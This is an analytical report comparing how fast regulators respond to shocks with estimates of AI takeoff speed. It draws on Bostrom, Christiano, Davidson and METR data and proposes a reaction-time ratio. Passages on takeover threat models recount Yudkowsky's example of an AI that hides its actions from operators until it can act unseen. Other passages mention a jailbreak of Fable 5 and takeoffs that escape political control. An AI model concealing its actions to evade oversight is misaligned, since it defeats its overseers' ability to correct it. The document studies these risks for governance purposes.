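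Having a visible event with a clear date helps explain Australia's speed after Christchurch. But the EU took 776 days after the same attack, even though it already had a bill. The fastest response in the table, the Commerce Department's action on Fable 5, followed no public disaster. It came after a phone call from an executive about a jailbreak that few people outside Amazon and Anthropic knew of.

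Regulators should find it easier to deal with a few firms they can name, but that does not guarantee a fast response. TSA did act quickly, with directives covering about a hundred pipeline companies. A handful of well-known companies run the main social media platforms, yet Congress has passed no general law to protect children on them in more than 1,786 days. Large firms can also afford to fight a rule, as Citadel Securities did over the cost of the audit trail.

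Temporary measures ought to come sooner because a mistake does less harm. The SEC's six-month pilot and the Fable controls, which lasted 18 days, fit this pattern, but the DEA's temporary ban on fentanyl-related substances took 935 days. Most of that time passed before the agency decided to ban the whole class.

The idea that regulators act faster when people agree on the cause of a problem fits the long argument over children and social media, which took 2,165 days to produce a statute in Britain. The flash crash is a counterexample, because the SEC approved trading pauses 112 days before regulators published their explanation of the crash. Dual_EC_DRBG is also a counterexample, because hardly anyone defended the algorithm and NIST still took 657 days to remove it. Agreement may matter more for a lasting law than for a temporary measure.

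A dozen hand-picked cases are not enough to separate the effects of these five factors. The Fable order combined an existing power, a single company and a reversible measure, so we cannot tell which of them explains the three-day response. Five yes-or-no factors have 32 possible combinations, more than the number of responses in the table. The direction of cause is also unclear, since being in a hurry may lead officials to choose a temporary measure.

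The US reporting law came 312 days after the Colonial attack, but only 19 days after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), fears of cyberattacks linked to conflicts such as that war had made the need for reporting more urgent. Part of the 312 days may therefore reflect the response to the invasion rather than to the Colonial attack.

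### Orders and permissions from Congress

The evidence is better on whether a law's wording affects how soon an agency acts. Researchers writing in The Regulatory Review collected almost 350 statutes, passed over four decades, that gave the US Department of the Interior new power to make rules. They matched each statute to the department's draft rules and measured the time from the statute to the first draft.

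When a statute said that the department "shall" or "must" write a rule, the median wait for a draft was just over a year. When Congress gave the department more discretion, typically by saying that it "may" write one, the median was many years. After one year, about half of the mandatory statutes had produced a draft, compared with fewer than a fifth of the discretionary ones. After four years, the shares were about 60 and 25 percent. Discretionary statutes outnumbered mandatory ones by four to one, and many never led to a draft. The calculation includes those unanswered statutes as open cases, because an average based only on finished rules would leave them out and understate the wait.

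The result might partly reflect when Congress chooses to give a firm order. It may do so when a rule is urgent or easy to write, and such rules would have come sooner anyway. The researchers allowed for some of this by comparing statutes of similar length and importance. But they studied only one department, included no statutes after 1987, and measured the time to a draft rule, which is not binding.

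Still, the two cybersecurity cases fit the pattern. TSA was allowed to regulate pipelines but didn't do so until after an attack, while CISA, which was required to propose a reporting rule, did so only 20 days late.

The study also found that agencies respond sooner when Congress sets a deadline or holds hearings before passing the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that Congress can set either a nonbinding time frame or a hard deadline. If it sets neither, the agency must act "within a reasonable time". Agencies often miss even hard deadlines. R Street's *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (2015) covers 1995 to 2014, and R Street's *Opportunity Denied* reports that agencies met only half of the deadlines.

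### Disasters that change nothing

Political scientists call a sudden disaster that moves a problem up the agenda a "focusing event". John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later gave it a testable definition. Under Birkland's definition, the event is sudden and fairly rare, it causes harm or reveals that harm is possible, the harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. The flash crash and the Christchurch attack meet this definition, but Molly Russell's death does not, because the public did not learn about the posts on her account until 14 months later.

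Birkland calls these events *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand whether they will change anything. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that many do not. School shootings in the United States get a great deal of attention but seldom lead to new policy, partly because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, by contrast, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The poisoned elixir of 1937 had much the same effect on American drug law.

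Comparisons across many disasters give even less reason to expect reform. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster*, compared natural disasters in 85 countries in 2007–2011 with changes in those countries' policies for reducing disaster risk by 2011–2015. Countries with more disasters, or with deadlier and costlier ones, improved their policies no more than the others did, and if anything slightly less. However, governments scored their own progress, so the measure is rough, and a few years may be too short for a major law to appear.

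*Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift* (Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold, 2024) studied a single country, Switzerland, over a much longer period (1848 to 2020). It found that disasters had more effect on policy, though only three of the 13 major floods it identified, in 1868, 1987 and 2005, led to a fundamental change in flood policy. These were the three costliest floods, but each change also needed an organised group that already wanted a different policy. Before the 1868 flood, for example, Swiss foresters had been warning that cutting down forests made floods worse. Press coverage mattered less, since only the 2005 flood received a lot of it.

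Even the successful Swiss cases were slow. The main statute came nine years after the 1868 flood and four years after the 1987 flood. Glaus and colleagues count a flood as having had no focusing effect if it led only to small legal changes.

Deaths seem to matter more for local governments in the United States. Rosbach's *Natural disasters must be unusual or deadly to prompt local climate policy* describes a comparison of 15 extreme weather events between 2012 and 2017. Communities adopted new policies for future disasters only after an event with many deaths or a presidential disaster declaration, and some changed nothing even then. Those that acted mostly built things like levees and tornado shelters.

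This research makes the quick responses in the table look less typical and suggests why the children's cases took so long. According to DeLeo and colleagues, officials usually learn about slow harms through statistics that build up over time. Those statistics can have as much effect as a sudden disaster if they rise fast enough, as they did in the Ebola epidemic of 2014. The evidence on social media and children has built up slowly and is mixed.

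### Speed and quality

Several of the fast responses had faults that a slower process might have caught. For example, one mistaken trade could set off a trading pause, and an Australian law set no fixed deadline for removing videos. TSA first gave pipeline companies 12 hours to report an incident, then extended that to 24 hours a year later to match its requirements for other transport companies, according to DHS.

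Temporary measures were easier to correct. The SEC replaced its pauses and TSA rewrote its directive, but Australia's Parliament had made its law permanent. A temporary rule can also serve as a trial for a permanent one. TSA (2024) describes its proposed permanent rule as building on the yearly directives it had issued since 2021, so operators could comment from experience.

Delays in controlling deadly drugs probably did more serious harm. Britain took 20 months to follow its experts' advice on nitazenes, and the European Commission proposed banning 5-IT only after the deaths had stopped.

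A slow process does not guarantee a good result, but the extra time is worth having when people use it to look for faults. During NIST's long post-quantum cryptography competition, researchers found a serious flaw in a finalist. By contrast, much of the 14 years it took to complete the SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail went on late plans, replacing a contractor and waiting for approval.

### Ways to shorten the wait

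**Triggers fixed in advance** let a response start without anyone having to decide during the crisis. The Chicago exchange's five-second pause and the market-wide halts of March 2020 both worked this way. However, the threshold may be badly chosen. After the flash crash, SEC staff asked the exchanges to reconsider the old market-wide halt because prices so rarely reached its threshold. A sensitive trigger can also pause trading too often, as probably happened in August 2015. Exchanges can test a threshold against decades of past prices, but there is little data for testing a trigger for a new hazard. Companies may also learn to stay just below a published limit.

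**Class-wide rules**, such as the DEA's 2018 order on fentanyl-related substances, save authorities from starting again with each new variant. But they may ban harmless substances, and they don't cover dangerous ones outside the class, such as the nitazenes.

**Reporting duties** shorten the detection lag, at least for problems a company knows about. A short deadline might have brought forward Anthropic's disclosure of the false police tip. It would have done little about the SolarWinds breach, which the company had not noticed. Reports are also more useful when combined. Mascellino reports that CISA introduced a more detailed form in November 2026, partly to connect attacks that would otherwise look unrelated.

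Reporting requirements create paperwork, and more of it when agencies do not coordinate. GAO warns about cybersecurity requirements that overlap, duplicate or conflict with one another. The Congressional Research Service counts three agencies with overlapping jurisdiction inside DHS alone. A central store of reports can also attract thieves, as the SEC feared with the audit trail.

**Standing emergency powers** produced the responses on days 3 and 20. They are the easiest of the four to misuse, because an official can act before anyone has reviewed the reasons. For example, no court ruled on the Fable controls.

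Expiry dates and outside review should limit that risk, but both can weaken over time. TSA's directives normally expire within a year. According to DHS, TSA's oversight board allowed it in 2024 to extend both pipeline directives beyond that, as long as TSA changed nothing else, found that conditions warranted the extension and told the board. Early in 2026, nearly five years after the Colonial attack, pipeline companies still had to submit security plans to TSA under the same series of emergency directives, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA*. Congress could require any agency that uses an emergency power to propose a permanent rule by a set date. The Interior Department study suggests that such a requirement would help, although agencies would probably miss many of the deadlines.

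## Measuring AI takeoff against institutional reaction time

Across the 20 responses, the median time from shock to first binding act was 477 days. Whether that is too slow for AI depends on how much AI changes in that time, so we need to compare it with the length of a takeoff. Researchers have defined that length in at least three ways.

### Definitions of takeoff speed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies AI takeoffs by the time from human-level machine intelligence to intelligence far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary written for an online reading group. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* describes his argument that people would have time to coordinate in a slow takeoff but no time to react in a fast one. But he does not tie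 the categories to any particular institution, and the moderate one is too broad to be much use to a regulator. It includes both a two-month takeoff, long enough for the SEC to have approved its trading pauses, and a nine-year one, at least twice as long as the EU took to pass the AI Act.

Bostrom models a system's rate of improvement as the effort put into making it smarter, divided by how hard that is. After a point he calls "crossover", most of the effort comes from the AI itself, so each improvement speeds up the next. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one. The reading-group summary gives reasons to doubt the argument, mainly that it assumes an AI project would reach crossover soon after human level.

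*Takeoff Speeds* (2018), an essay by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At a more familiar rate of roughly 3 percent, doubling takes about 23 years. A slow takeoff would therefore be hard to miss, and governments would have several years of upheaval to react to.

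Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden takeoff, disputed this in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. He thought economic growth might stay near 5 percent a year until the day an AI took over, partly because regulation and reluctance would keep earlier systems from spreading through the economy. If he is right, slow institutions would hold down growth and so lose a possible warning of takeoff.

Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measures takeoff from the point where AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point where it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them. Davidson concedes that 20 percent is fairly arbitrary. He thought a few isolated successes, such as driverless cars, could account for 5 percent,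 and that by 50 percent AI might already be transforming the world.

Davidson estimates the length of this takeoff by dividing the increase in "effective compute" needed to train the later system by how fast developers can add it. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. His best guess is that the later system needs 10,000 times as much, or four factors of ten. Human investment alone would add about half a factor of ten each year, so the takeoff would take eight years. AI that helps with the research shortens this, and the median of his simulations is about three years. A tenth of the simulations finish in under 0.8 years, and another tenth take more than 12.5.

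Davidson expects the next stage, from AI that matches professionals at nearly everything to AI far beyond them, to take less than a year. Bostrom's "takeoff" refers roughly to this stage, so two people who agree about every event could still report takeoffs of three years and under one year because they define the term differently. Davidson also finds that takeoff is shorter if human-level AI is easier to build. His model's median date for human-level AI was 2043. By the same reasoning, anyone who now expects it much sooner should probably expect a takeoff of less than three years.

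### The argument that five years could be fast

*Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]*, a set of notes from June 2013 posted on the discussion site LessWrong, compares the speed of AI takeoff with the speed of law. It distinguishes a "regulatory delay", the time a working technology waits for permission, from a "regulatory lag", the time between a technology becoming feasible and the rules that react to it. Software mostly needed no permission, so AI would be subject to a lag. Few researchers had measured lags, and the nearest evidence included a 1979 study of car insurance, in which price changes took 11 months in unregulated US states and 21 months in regulated ones.

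The notes' own estimates of regulatory response times are therefore more than five years for high-frequency trading, more than six for self-driving cars and about 30 for computer hacking. These estimates suggest that Western political systems respond on the scale of political cycles. If so, an AI takeoff lasting half a decade or more could escape meaningful political control, especially if the AI avoided obvious mistakes. That would make the takeoff fast in effect, although Bostrom would call it moderate.

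The flash crash is a good test of the first estimate, because the notes quote an account of the SEC's quick response but still put the lag at more than five years. A lag of either 35 days or about five years is defensible, depending on the starting point. The first trading pauses came in June 2010, 35 days after the crash. High-frequency trading had been possible since 1998 but stayed marginal until 2005, roughly five years before the pauses.

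The notes also use a stricter standard for what counts as a response. They describe the SEC's early changes as doing little about high-frequency trading, and predict no significant regulation of it for years. That prediction was mostly right. EU rules on algorithmic trading applied only from January 2018, 91 months after the crash, and the US audit trail took even longer. But in November 2010 the SEC required brokers to run automatic checks on customers' orders before they reached an exchange. The SEC had proposed that rule in January, before the crash, so this is another case of an authority finishing something it had already started.

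The figure for hacking looks too high. The count in the notes starts in the mid-1960s, when hobbyists discovered how to get free telephone calls by playing tones down the line. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act about 20 years later, in 1986, and counting to a large police operation against hackers in 1990 gives about 25 years. For driverless cars, the essay on six AI milestones gives 24 months in the United States, presumably because its count starts at a later point in their development.

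What these lags imply for AI takeoff depends on how early mistakes become obvious. A five-year takeoff could well end before the law responded if nothing went visibly wrong until near the end. If something like the flash crash happened in the first year, and a regulator already had the power to act, the first order might come within weeks, though a lasting rule could still take longer than the takeoff.

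### The reaction-time ratio

Whether a takeoff is fast or slow depends on the response it is compared with. The reaction-time ratio, which is new and not an established statistic, is *T* / *L*, where *T* is the length of the takeoff and *L* is the time a particular response takes to arrive. If the ratio is below 1, the response arrives after the takeoff is over. If it is 3, an institution has time to respond, discover a mistake and try again.

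The table divides five possible takeoff lengths by four latencies from the cases above. The ratios in the last column are upper bounds, because the median latency used there is a lower bound.

| Length of takeoff | Export controls on Fable 5: 3 days | Trading pauses: 35 days | Median first binding act: 477 days | Median rule in operation: at least 1,365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.004 | At most 0.0015 |
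| 6 months | 61 | 5.2 | 0.4 | At most 0.13 |
| 3 years | 365 | 31 | 2.3 | At most 0.8 |
| 5 years | 609 | 52 | 3.8 | At most 1.3 |
| 20 years | 2,435 | 209 | 15 | At most 5.4 |

Bostrom would call the takeoffs in the three middle rows moderate, but a typical first binding act would come after the six-month takeoff had ended and before the midpoint of the three-year one. Three years is much longer than the SEC took to pause trading, but shorter than a typical rule in these cases took to come into operation.

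Davidson's simulations give a rough estimate of how often each response would be too late. In a fifth of them, takeoff finishes within 1.2 years, so a response that took 477 days, or 1.3 years, would be too late in slightly more than a fifth. A rule that took 1,365 days would be too late in more than half. Davidson's personal estimate, which adjusts for things the model leaves out, is a 3 percent chance that takeoff lasts less than 0.1 years. That is about 37 days, close to the response time for the trading pauses.

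A ratio above 1 does not guarantee that a response comes in time, because the shock that prompts it may come late in the takeoff. If the shock happens *s* months after the takeoff begins, the response is in time only if *s* + *L* is less than *T*. Suppose a takeoff lasts 36 months and the first alarming incident comes in month 30. A 12-month response gives a ratio of 3 but arrives in month 42, six months after the takeoff ends.

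Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express a similar idea as an inequality, τ<sub>capability</sub> < τ<sub>response</sub>. Here τ<sub>capability</sub> is the typical interval between consequential changes to the AI systems in use, and τ<sub>response</sub> is the time needed to assess those changes and put an adequate response in place. Whenever the inequality holds, the first divided by the second is below 1, just as with the reaction-time ratio. But the inequality covers a single step, while the ratio covers the whole takeoff, so a regulator could be two models behind throughout a ten-year takeoff and still finish a permanent rule before the end.

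Hung and colleagues cite the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, less than 100 days, as a rough value for the left side of the inequality. Of the 20 responses compared earlier, 15 took longer than 100 days to produce a first binding act. GPT-5.1 was a modest upgrade, though, and many new models need no new rule. Sienicki and Sienicki say the inequality alone doesn't show that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may cover the new system and a developer can hold it back until an adequate response is ready. They see cause for concern when developers repeatedly deploy consequential changes that nobody has had time to assess.

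### An example with METR's doubling time

Nobody knows in advance how long a takeoff would last, but we can calculate how far AI would advance on one measure while an institution was responding. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

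If that rate holds, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(L/3.6) during a response with a latency of L months. In January, METR (2026) had reported slower rates, with a doubling every 131 days for models since 2023 and about every 196 days over its whole record. The table shows the growth at all three rates.

| Latency | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 131 days | Growth at 196 days |
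|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 days (trading pauses) | 0.3 | 1.25 times | 1.2 times | 1.13 times |
| 12 months (median US rule, from proposal to adoption) | 3.3 | About 10 times | About 7 times | About 3.6 times |
| 477 days (median first binding act) | 4.4 | About 20 times | About 13 times | About 5 times |
| 2,032 days (Failure-First's median for AI) | 18.6 | About 390,000 times | About 47,000 times | About 1,300 times |

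At any of these rates, officials who act within 35 days face models much like the ones that prompted them to act. An agency that takes 12 months to finalize a proposed rule has to regulate models with horizons several times longer than those of the models that existed when it proposed the rule. The exact multiple depends on the rate, but not enough to change the conclusion.

The bottom row mainly shows how unreliable long extrapolations are, and is not a forecast of what AI will do in the 2030s. The three results differ by a factor of about 300, although all three rates come from METR. Multiplying 27 hours by 390,000 gives more than 10 million hours, which is over 5,000 years of full-time work for one person. Nobody could time people on such a task, so the measure would lose its meaning long before that point. The figure of 2,032 days is also uncertain because it is based on nine completed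 cases.

Even a well-measured trend gives an imprecise projection over such a long period. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A 10 percent error makes almost no difference over 35 days, but over 2,032 days, a doubling time 10 percent longer would cut the projection from 390,000 to about 120,000, and one 10 percent shorter would raise it to about 1.6 million.

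The rate may also change. *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand as quickly. METR's trend showed no sign of a slowdown by November 2026, with a doubling every 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at the same pace or accelerate dramatically.

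### Why a task horizon is not a takeoff

The amount of progress behind each doubling of the time horizon varies. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily for longer ones. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broader point that AI has no scale on which one unit always means the same improvement. "Ten times" in the table means tasks ten times as long, and does not establish how much more capable or dangerous a model is.

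Individual estimates are also noisy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reports that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. The interval is wide because the test had too few long tasks that the model could not do.

Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check, which suits the way developers train models. Models did worse on the tasks in METR's update that require judgment. They also designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI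 and Google published on their internal AI use. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work grew as fast as benchmark horizons, a factor of 33 would mean a lag of about 18 months, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

No particular time horizon marks the end of a takeoff. Davidson defines takeoff by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate, and Christiano defines it by world output. Nobody has a reliable way to convert a time horizon, which is measured in hours of software work, into either.

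AI's effect on AI research is closer to what Bostrom meant by crossover. A METR team studied this effect at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their previous pace, and the team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

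Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates by naive extrapolation that AI would reach superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A one-year takeoff would have a reaction-time ratio of about 10 for the trading pauses and 0.8 for the median first binding act. One company's speed-up, measured mostly on tasks with clear answers, is weak evidence for such a short takeoff, but it is better evidence than the length of tasks AI can complete because it concerns the feedback that would drive such a takeoff.

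### Calendar time and useful work

*Redefining Fast Takeoff* argues against measuring takeoff in calendar time. In one of its examples, developers reach human-level AI by simulating people who keep their human values. The simulated people could do years of careful work in days, so people might control a takeoff that lasted less than a week. In a less exotic example, automation might make every computer scientist 100 times as effective. The post therefore proposes measuring how much useful work on AI alignment humanity can do during the takeoff, perhaps by counting safety papers.

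Something like this may already be happening. Cotra reasons that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so doubling the pace would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Improving them takes experiments as well as labour, and in a simple model labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings the estimate to about ten times. Cotra compares this to living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

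The objection is right about research. A year in which safety researchers can do ten years' work is worth more than an ordinary year, provided AI helps them as much as it helps the people making models more capable. The objection is weaker when the response is a law, because a 60-day comment period lasts 60 days however much work a laboratory does in the meantime. Court deadlines and the gap between elections are just as fixed. Useful work is also hard to measure, as a comment on the post points out, because nobody knows how much of it alignment requires. Calendar time is therefore the better unit for institutions, while useful work is better for technical safety research if anyone can measure it.

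Institutions might also use AI to work faster, for example to sort thousands of public comments, compare a draft with existing rules or estimate costs. If a rule takes *w* months of work and *f* months of fixed waiting, and AI makes the work *k* times as fast, the latency falls from *w* + *f* to *w*/*k* + *f*. For a hypothetical rule that takes nine months of work and three of compulsory waiting, a tenfold speed-up of the work cuts the total from 12 months to 3.9. Further speed-ups could not bring it below three months. METR's horizons would still double once during those 3.9 months.

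To shorten the response further, a government has to change the fixed part, as Congress did when it let TSA skip public comment. Disputes may be harder to shorten. Faster drafting would not have made France and Germany accept binding rules on general-purpose models, or settled who should pay for the SEC's audit trail. Companies and campaigners could also use AI to send agencies more comments and file more lawsuits against them.

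### Rules that come first, and takeoffs without accidents

Some rules, such as automatic trading halts and NIST's post-quantum standards, are in place before the shock. Their latency is negative, so the ratio has no useful meaning. The important interval for these rules is preparation time, which was almost 92 months for NIST's standards.

An early rule also has to cover the technology that arrives. China's deep-synthesis rule came before ChatGPT, but the regulator still had to write another for chatbots. Liu proposes tracking coverage separately from the time companies take to report and the time institutions take to respond. The reaction-time ratio accounts for only the last of these.

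A more serious problem is that a takeoff may not produce a shock that prompts regulators to start responding. The 2013 notes allow for this in their remark about obvious mistakes, and it was a central disagreement in the 2021 exchange. Christiano expected extremely powerful AI to emerge in a world where strange things were already happening and people were already alarmed. Yudkowsky thought there might be no useful warning. In his example, an AI that could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing would not act, because its operators would catch it, while one that could hide everything would act, so a smaller incident need not come first. He also doubted that alarm would lead to suitable action, citing the slow political response to Covid.

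In 2026, Mythos and Fable 5 alarmed officials, who acted within days of learning about the jailbreak, as Christiano's view would suggest. But by December the alarm had not led to a law on frontier models, which fits Yudkowsky's low expectations of governments.

A recent AI milestone may also have passed unnoticed. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. On 5 November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If they had, 113 days passed before the public heard, about the time of one doubling on METR's trend. Nobody was hurt, so a regulator waiting for an accident would have had no event from which to measure its response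 time.

Regulatory latency could be measured from the crossing of a preset threshold instead of from an accident, but only if somebody outside the company can see the measurement. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's work, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers. That concern is fair, but the redactions leave other people with a conclusion they cannot check. Without an accident or a visible threshold, the latency has no start date, and the ratio should be recorded as unknown.

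### Prompt but inadequate responses

A quick response can give a reassuringly high ratio even when it achieves little. TSA issued a reporting directive 20 days after the Colonial attack and required defences on day 80. For a six-month takeoff, the first response gives a ratio of 9 and the second gives 2.3. The export controls on Fable 5 give a higher ratio than either, but they lasted 18 days.

Sienicki and Sienicki avoid this by counting only the time to an *adequate* response. That standard is right in principle but hard to apply before the danger is over. Regulators needed several attempts to design a good trading pause after the flash crash, even though the damage was limited and the data were eventually complete. Nobody can say with confidence which response would be enough for a kind of AI that does not exist yet.

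Low ratios are therefore more informative than high ones. If the first binding act would come after a takeoff had ended, an adequate response that had to start from scratch would come even later. A ratio of 10 shows only that somebody would have had time to act, not that the response would have been adequate.

### Slow adoption

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of their effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Candidate drugs, for example, still have to go through years of clinical trials, however quickly AI finds them. If this view is right, takeoff as society experiences it could last decades even if takeoff inside a laboratory lasted months, and most of the response times measured so far would be short enough for regulators to keep up.

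They also doubt that AI is close to doing research on its own. They see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. This is compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, since AI can speed up human researchers greatly without being able to replace them. Davidson's report is also compatible with slow adoption, because his simulations ignore delays between developing AI and deploying it, and his takeoff ends when AI *could* automate every cognitive task, whether or not it has.

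How reassuring this is depends on whether the harm requires widespread adoption. Job losses do, since an employer has to buy the system and reorganise work around it. For such harms, takeoff should proceed at the pace of adoption, and regulators probably have years to respond. But a single criminal group can use a model like Mythos to attack a hospital before the rest of the economy adopts it. AI companies can also use a new model for their own research long before most other organisations use it. For these harms, the relevant takeoff speed is how fast capabilities improve.

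Kapoor and colleagues do not want to leave slow institutions unchanged as a safeguard. They want regulators to ask whether drug testing could be faster, for example through computer simulation, and they consider society's resilience to AI failures the most neglected defence. Resilience has an advantage over regulatory response because tested backups and repaired software protect people on the first day of an attack, before any authority has responded.

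### Which latency to use

The right latency depends on what the institution would have to do before the takeoff ended.

| Question about a takeoff | Latency to compare it with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Could a government stop a company from offering a model? | Official notice to first binding act, under a standing authority | 1 day for Fable 5 |
| Could an authority act quickly after a visible accident? | Event to first binding act, under a standing authority | 20 days for pipelines, 35 for share trading |
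| Could an agency finish a rule it has already proposed? | Proposal to final rule | Median of 12 months for US federal rules |
| Would developers be under a lasting, enforceable duty? | Event to rule in operation | Median of at least 1,365 days |
| Would everyone have replaced a technology that AI had made unsafe? | Public warning to actual replacement | About 12 years for SHA-1 on public websites |
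| Would the authorities know that anything had happened? | Detection lag | 466 days for SolarWinds |

The first row would be 3 days if counted from the release of Fable 5 instead of from official notice. The row applies only to models that people cannot download.

All of these responses would be too slow for a takeoff at the short end of Bostrom's fast category, which would be over in minutes. Only a measure set up beforehand, like the five-second pause in Chicago, could work against it.
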